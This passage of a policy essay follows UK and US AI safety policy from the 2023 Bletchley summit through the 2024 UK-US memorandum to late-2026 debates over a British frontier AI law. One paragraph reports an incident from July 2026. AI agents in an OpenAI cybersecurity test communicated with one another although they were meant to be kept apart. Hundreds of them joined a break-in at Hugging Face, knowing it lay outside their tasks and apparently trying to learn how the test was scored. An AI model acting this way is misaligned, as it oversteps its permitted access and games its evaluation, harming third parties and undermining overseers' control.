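On 2 November a reporter, probably Daniels (an aide called him "Eugene"), asked Harris whether the other leaders were starting to accept the "full spectrum" of risks. She replied that the American voice had been "significant" and that civil society needed an equal place in the discussion (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*). She did not name anyone who had changed their mind. Asked later about elections, she said disinformation was one of the biggest concerns of most leaders she had spoken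 to.

Overly gave the dispute more time in other episodes. On 20 October he and the reporter Brendan Bordelon discussed the millions of dollars that effective altruists were spending to influence AI policy in Washington. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, NAACP president Derrick Johnson argued that Washington must force technology companies to put people before profits. According to POLITICO, the pollster Daniel Colson told Overly on 6 December that Americans in both parties feared AI's destructive potential. Two days later Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society, argued for concentrating on AI's problems "here and now" instead of doomsday scenarios.

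Later evidence has made Sunak's concern about control much less speculative. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The investigators had incomplete records and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis. Some of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, which would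 not have been covered by the testing of public versions that Clifford had described to MPs. Even if frontier risks are real, there is still a case for acting on the harms Harris described, such as a faulty algorithm depriving someone of healthcare.

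## After the summit: Michelle Donelan on working with the United States

### A return visit, and a talk at Brookings

Michelle Donelan returned to the podcast on 15 November 2023, during a tour of Washington, Seattle and San Francisco. According to the notes to POLITICO Tech's *Inside Michelle Donelan’s British tech invasion* (2023), she told Overly how the two countries would work together against AI risks, and offered American policymakers advice on AI and online safety, though the notes do not include the advice. She had a law to recommend on online safety, the Online Safety Act, which sets duties for platforms on illegal and harmful content and had passed about three weeks earlier. She had no such law on AI, and the government had just left an AI bill out of the King's Speech, which lists the laws it plans for the coming session.

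The fullest record of her views that week is Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), the transcript of her appearance at the Washington think tank on 13 November. She was proudest of China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, which many commentators had thought she would never get. She also praised Bengio's scientific report and what she called a "landmark agreement" on testing models before release. The moderator had asked about successes or failures, but Donelan declined to discuss failures, saying the summit had none.

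She made the testing plan sound firmer than it was. She told the audience that the companies had agreed to testing before release, but five days earlier Clifford had told MPs that the companies could withdraw.

When asked whether existential risk was crowding out present harms, Donelan repeated the government's argument against duplicating other international work. She added that the summit had also covered societal harms, including bias and disinformation, and that she had led that discussion herself. She called disinformation a "live and real threat" to the coming British and American elections. These concerns are closer to Harris's list of dangers than to the two risks on the official agenda.

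Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, spoke on the panel afterwards. She said civil society groups had worried that the summit's framing was too narrow, and were pleasantly surprised that participants acknowledged today's problems. She also thought the summit's prominent date had pushed governments to finish their work, such as the executive order. The White House was already drafting the order, so the summit probably affected its timing more than its content.

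### Who would do what

Donelan wanted the British and American institutes to work "in lockstep". She told Brookings that the British institute could start at once because the Taskforce already had staff and money and had begun evaluating models. The American institute was not yet operating.

A consultant in the audience asked whether Britain might copy parts of the executive order, such as its reporting requirements. Donelan did not say, replying instead that the United States could do some things better because most of the companies were on American soil, and that Britain could lead in other ways, as it had by convening the summit. This division of labour was realistic but unequal, because Britain's head start would last only until the Americans caught up, while the companies were likely to remain under American jurisdiction.

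Donelan said Britain and the United States had a responsibility to compete with China and to stand up for democracy, freedom and fairness, but she also defended inviting China to Bletchley. She argued that AI does not stop at borders and that it would be naive to pretend one of the three leading AI nations did not exist. She had been "quite taken aback" by how willing the Chinese delegation was to engage. Countries can compete and still cooperate as long as they limit the cooperation to declarations and shared science, and the organisers had kept China out of the testing plan.

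### The one-clause bill

Donelan told one questioner at Brookings that Britain had never advocated a global regulator, much as she had suggested on POLITICO Tech in October. Roger Cochetti, who wrote on technology policy for The Hill, then said that companies accept regulation partly because it binds their competitors too, and asked how she could welcome regulation but not want it to be global. Donelan replied that countries would differ but needed some common themes. She said new models were due within six months, and nobody could wait for every country to pass a law.

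Donelan's argument at Brookings was about speed. She described her department's mantra as "regulate to innovate", because businesses want to know the rules before they make long-term investments, and she did not claim there that regulation would harm innovation.

A month later she did make that claim. On 13 December she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament, although every country would have to legislate eventually. She said a British law takes about a year to pass, which was too slow for the next models. She also said that the technology was changing faster than any before it and that no government fully understood the risks. She expected the EU's new AI Office to take two or three years to be fully working, by which time "this whole thing will have moved on dramatically". She added that a rushed law could stifle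 innovation, and that some EU member states feared their own AI Act would do so.

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the government's AI principles would stifle innovation. The government had set out these principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in a white paper that March for existing regulators to apply to AI. It had also said it expected to introduce such a legal duty.

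Donelan answered that regulators already had to obey the law and that the principles were just a starting point. When Clark asked again what the problem would be, Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to pass a single clause on one aspect of AI, and that a government ready to legislate would surely tackle other issues too. She said it first needed to understand the risks. When Clark suggested that she now had a broader bill in mind, she said that neither its contents nor its timing had been decided.

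She never explained how the clause would hold anyone back. A duty to consider safety and fairness is not tied to a specific technology or threshold, so it would not become outdated quickly either. Her objections are much stronger against a detailed law, such as one based on a fixed amount of computing power.

Her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, had a stronger defence. She told MPs that British regulation mostly prescribes outcomes, so regulators typically already had the powers they needed and the open questions were about guidance. Data protection law, for example, already required fairness. If she was right, the clause was unnecessary but harmless.

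Speed was a good reason to seek a voluntary agreement first, but it didn't justify putting off work on a bill. By Donelan's own estimate, a bill introduced that December could have become law by the end of 2024.

### The 2024 memorandum

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Donelan's third interview, POLITICO Tech's *What a U.S.-UK AI alliance really means* (2024), came out the next day. POLITICO described it in the episode notes as a conversation about what the agreement would mean in practice, but included none of her answers.

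The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the two institutes "intend to" do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information, in line with national laws, regulations and contracts.

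All five are intentions. The governments used firmer language only about developing similar partnerships with other countries, to which they "remain committed". The summary contains no budget, deadline or promise of access to unreleased models. The one measurable item, the joint test, concerned a model that the public could already use, which falls short of the pre-release testing that governments had discussed at Bletchley. The exception for contracts also mattered because both institutes relied on companies for access, and a company could in principle let one institute test a model on condition that it did not share the results.

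In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo said the partnership would speed up work on "the full spectrum of risks" to national security and society, and Donelan called it a "landmark moment". Two weeks later, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods, which would put them in a good position to evaluate the next generation of models.

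For a while the partnership went further than the text required. In late 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Britain also signed a similar memorandum with Australia, whose institute was still being set up when the Australian Government published its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* in May 2026.

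### New names and a dispute over access

Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

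The British institute has more than a hundred technical experts and tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and the risk of misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports the institute's recent finding that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours. A test that models can beat so quickly is no longer much use for measuring how much better the next model is, so the institute will need harder tests.

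The UK AI Security Institute also needs access to the models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

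The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Nothing in the published summary of the 2024 memorandum would have prevented the request. The companies' presence on American soil, which Donelan had told Brookings would let Washington do some things better, also let it interrupt Britain's testing with a request.

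### Frontier AI law in late 2026

In opposition, Labour wanted companies to report to a regulator before training the most capable AI models, but it has passed no frontier AI law since taking office in July 2024. In December 2025 the technology secretary told lawmakers that she expected no overarching AI bill in the next session either, according to Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*. Labour has kept the approach of Donelan's white paper. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), the government still held that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

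Ministers have struggled to agree on what to say about the most powerful models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that in September the government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower national security measures.

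Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's conference that month that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the computing power and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. Within weeks Narayan sounded more open to a bill. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

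Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds took a harder line on 6 December, telling the BBC that testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the frontier models. According to Constantin, officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Donelan had worried that a law would arrive too late or discourage companies from innovating, while Reynolds worried that American companies would stay away.

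That is a serious risk for a country with few frontier developers of its own, but the September dispute weakens the argument, because Britain nearly lost its early access without passing any law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. The MPs published the report on 18 November, less than three weeks before Reynolds spoke. They listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to demand access or halt a release. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, answered Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

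American lawmakers are acting without a global agreement, though Congress has only proposed bills. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws do not settle the argument over compulsory testing, which Reynolds opposed, but they make it harder to claim that no single country could regulate frontier AI at all. Britain could start with incident reporting, which would give its institute information without making a model's release depend on a British test.
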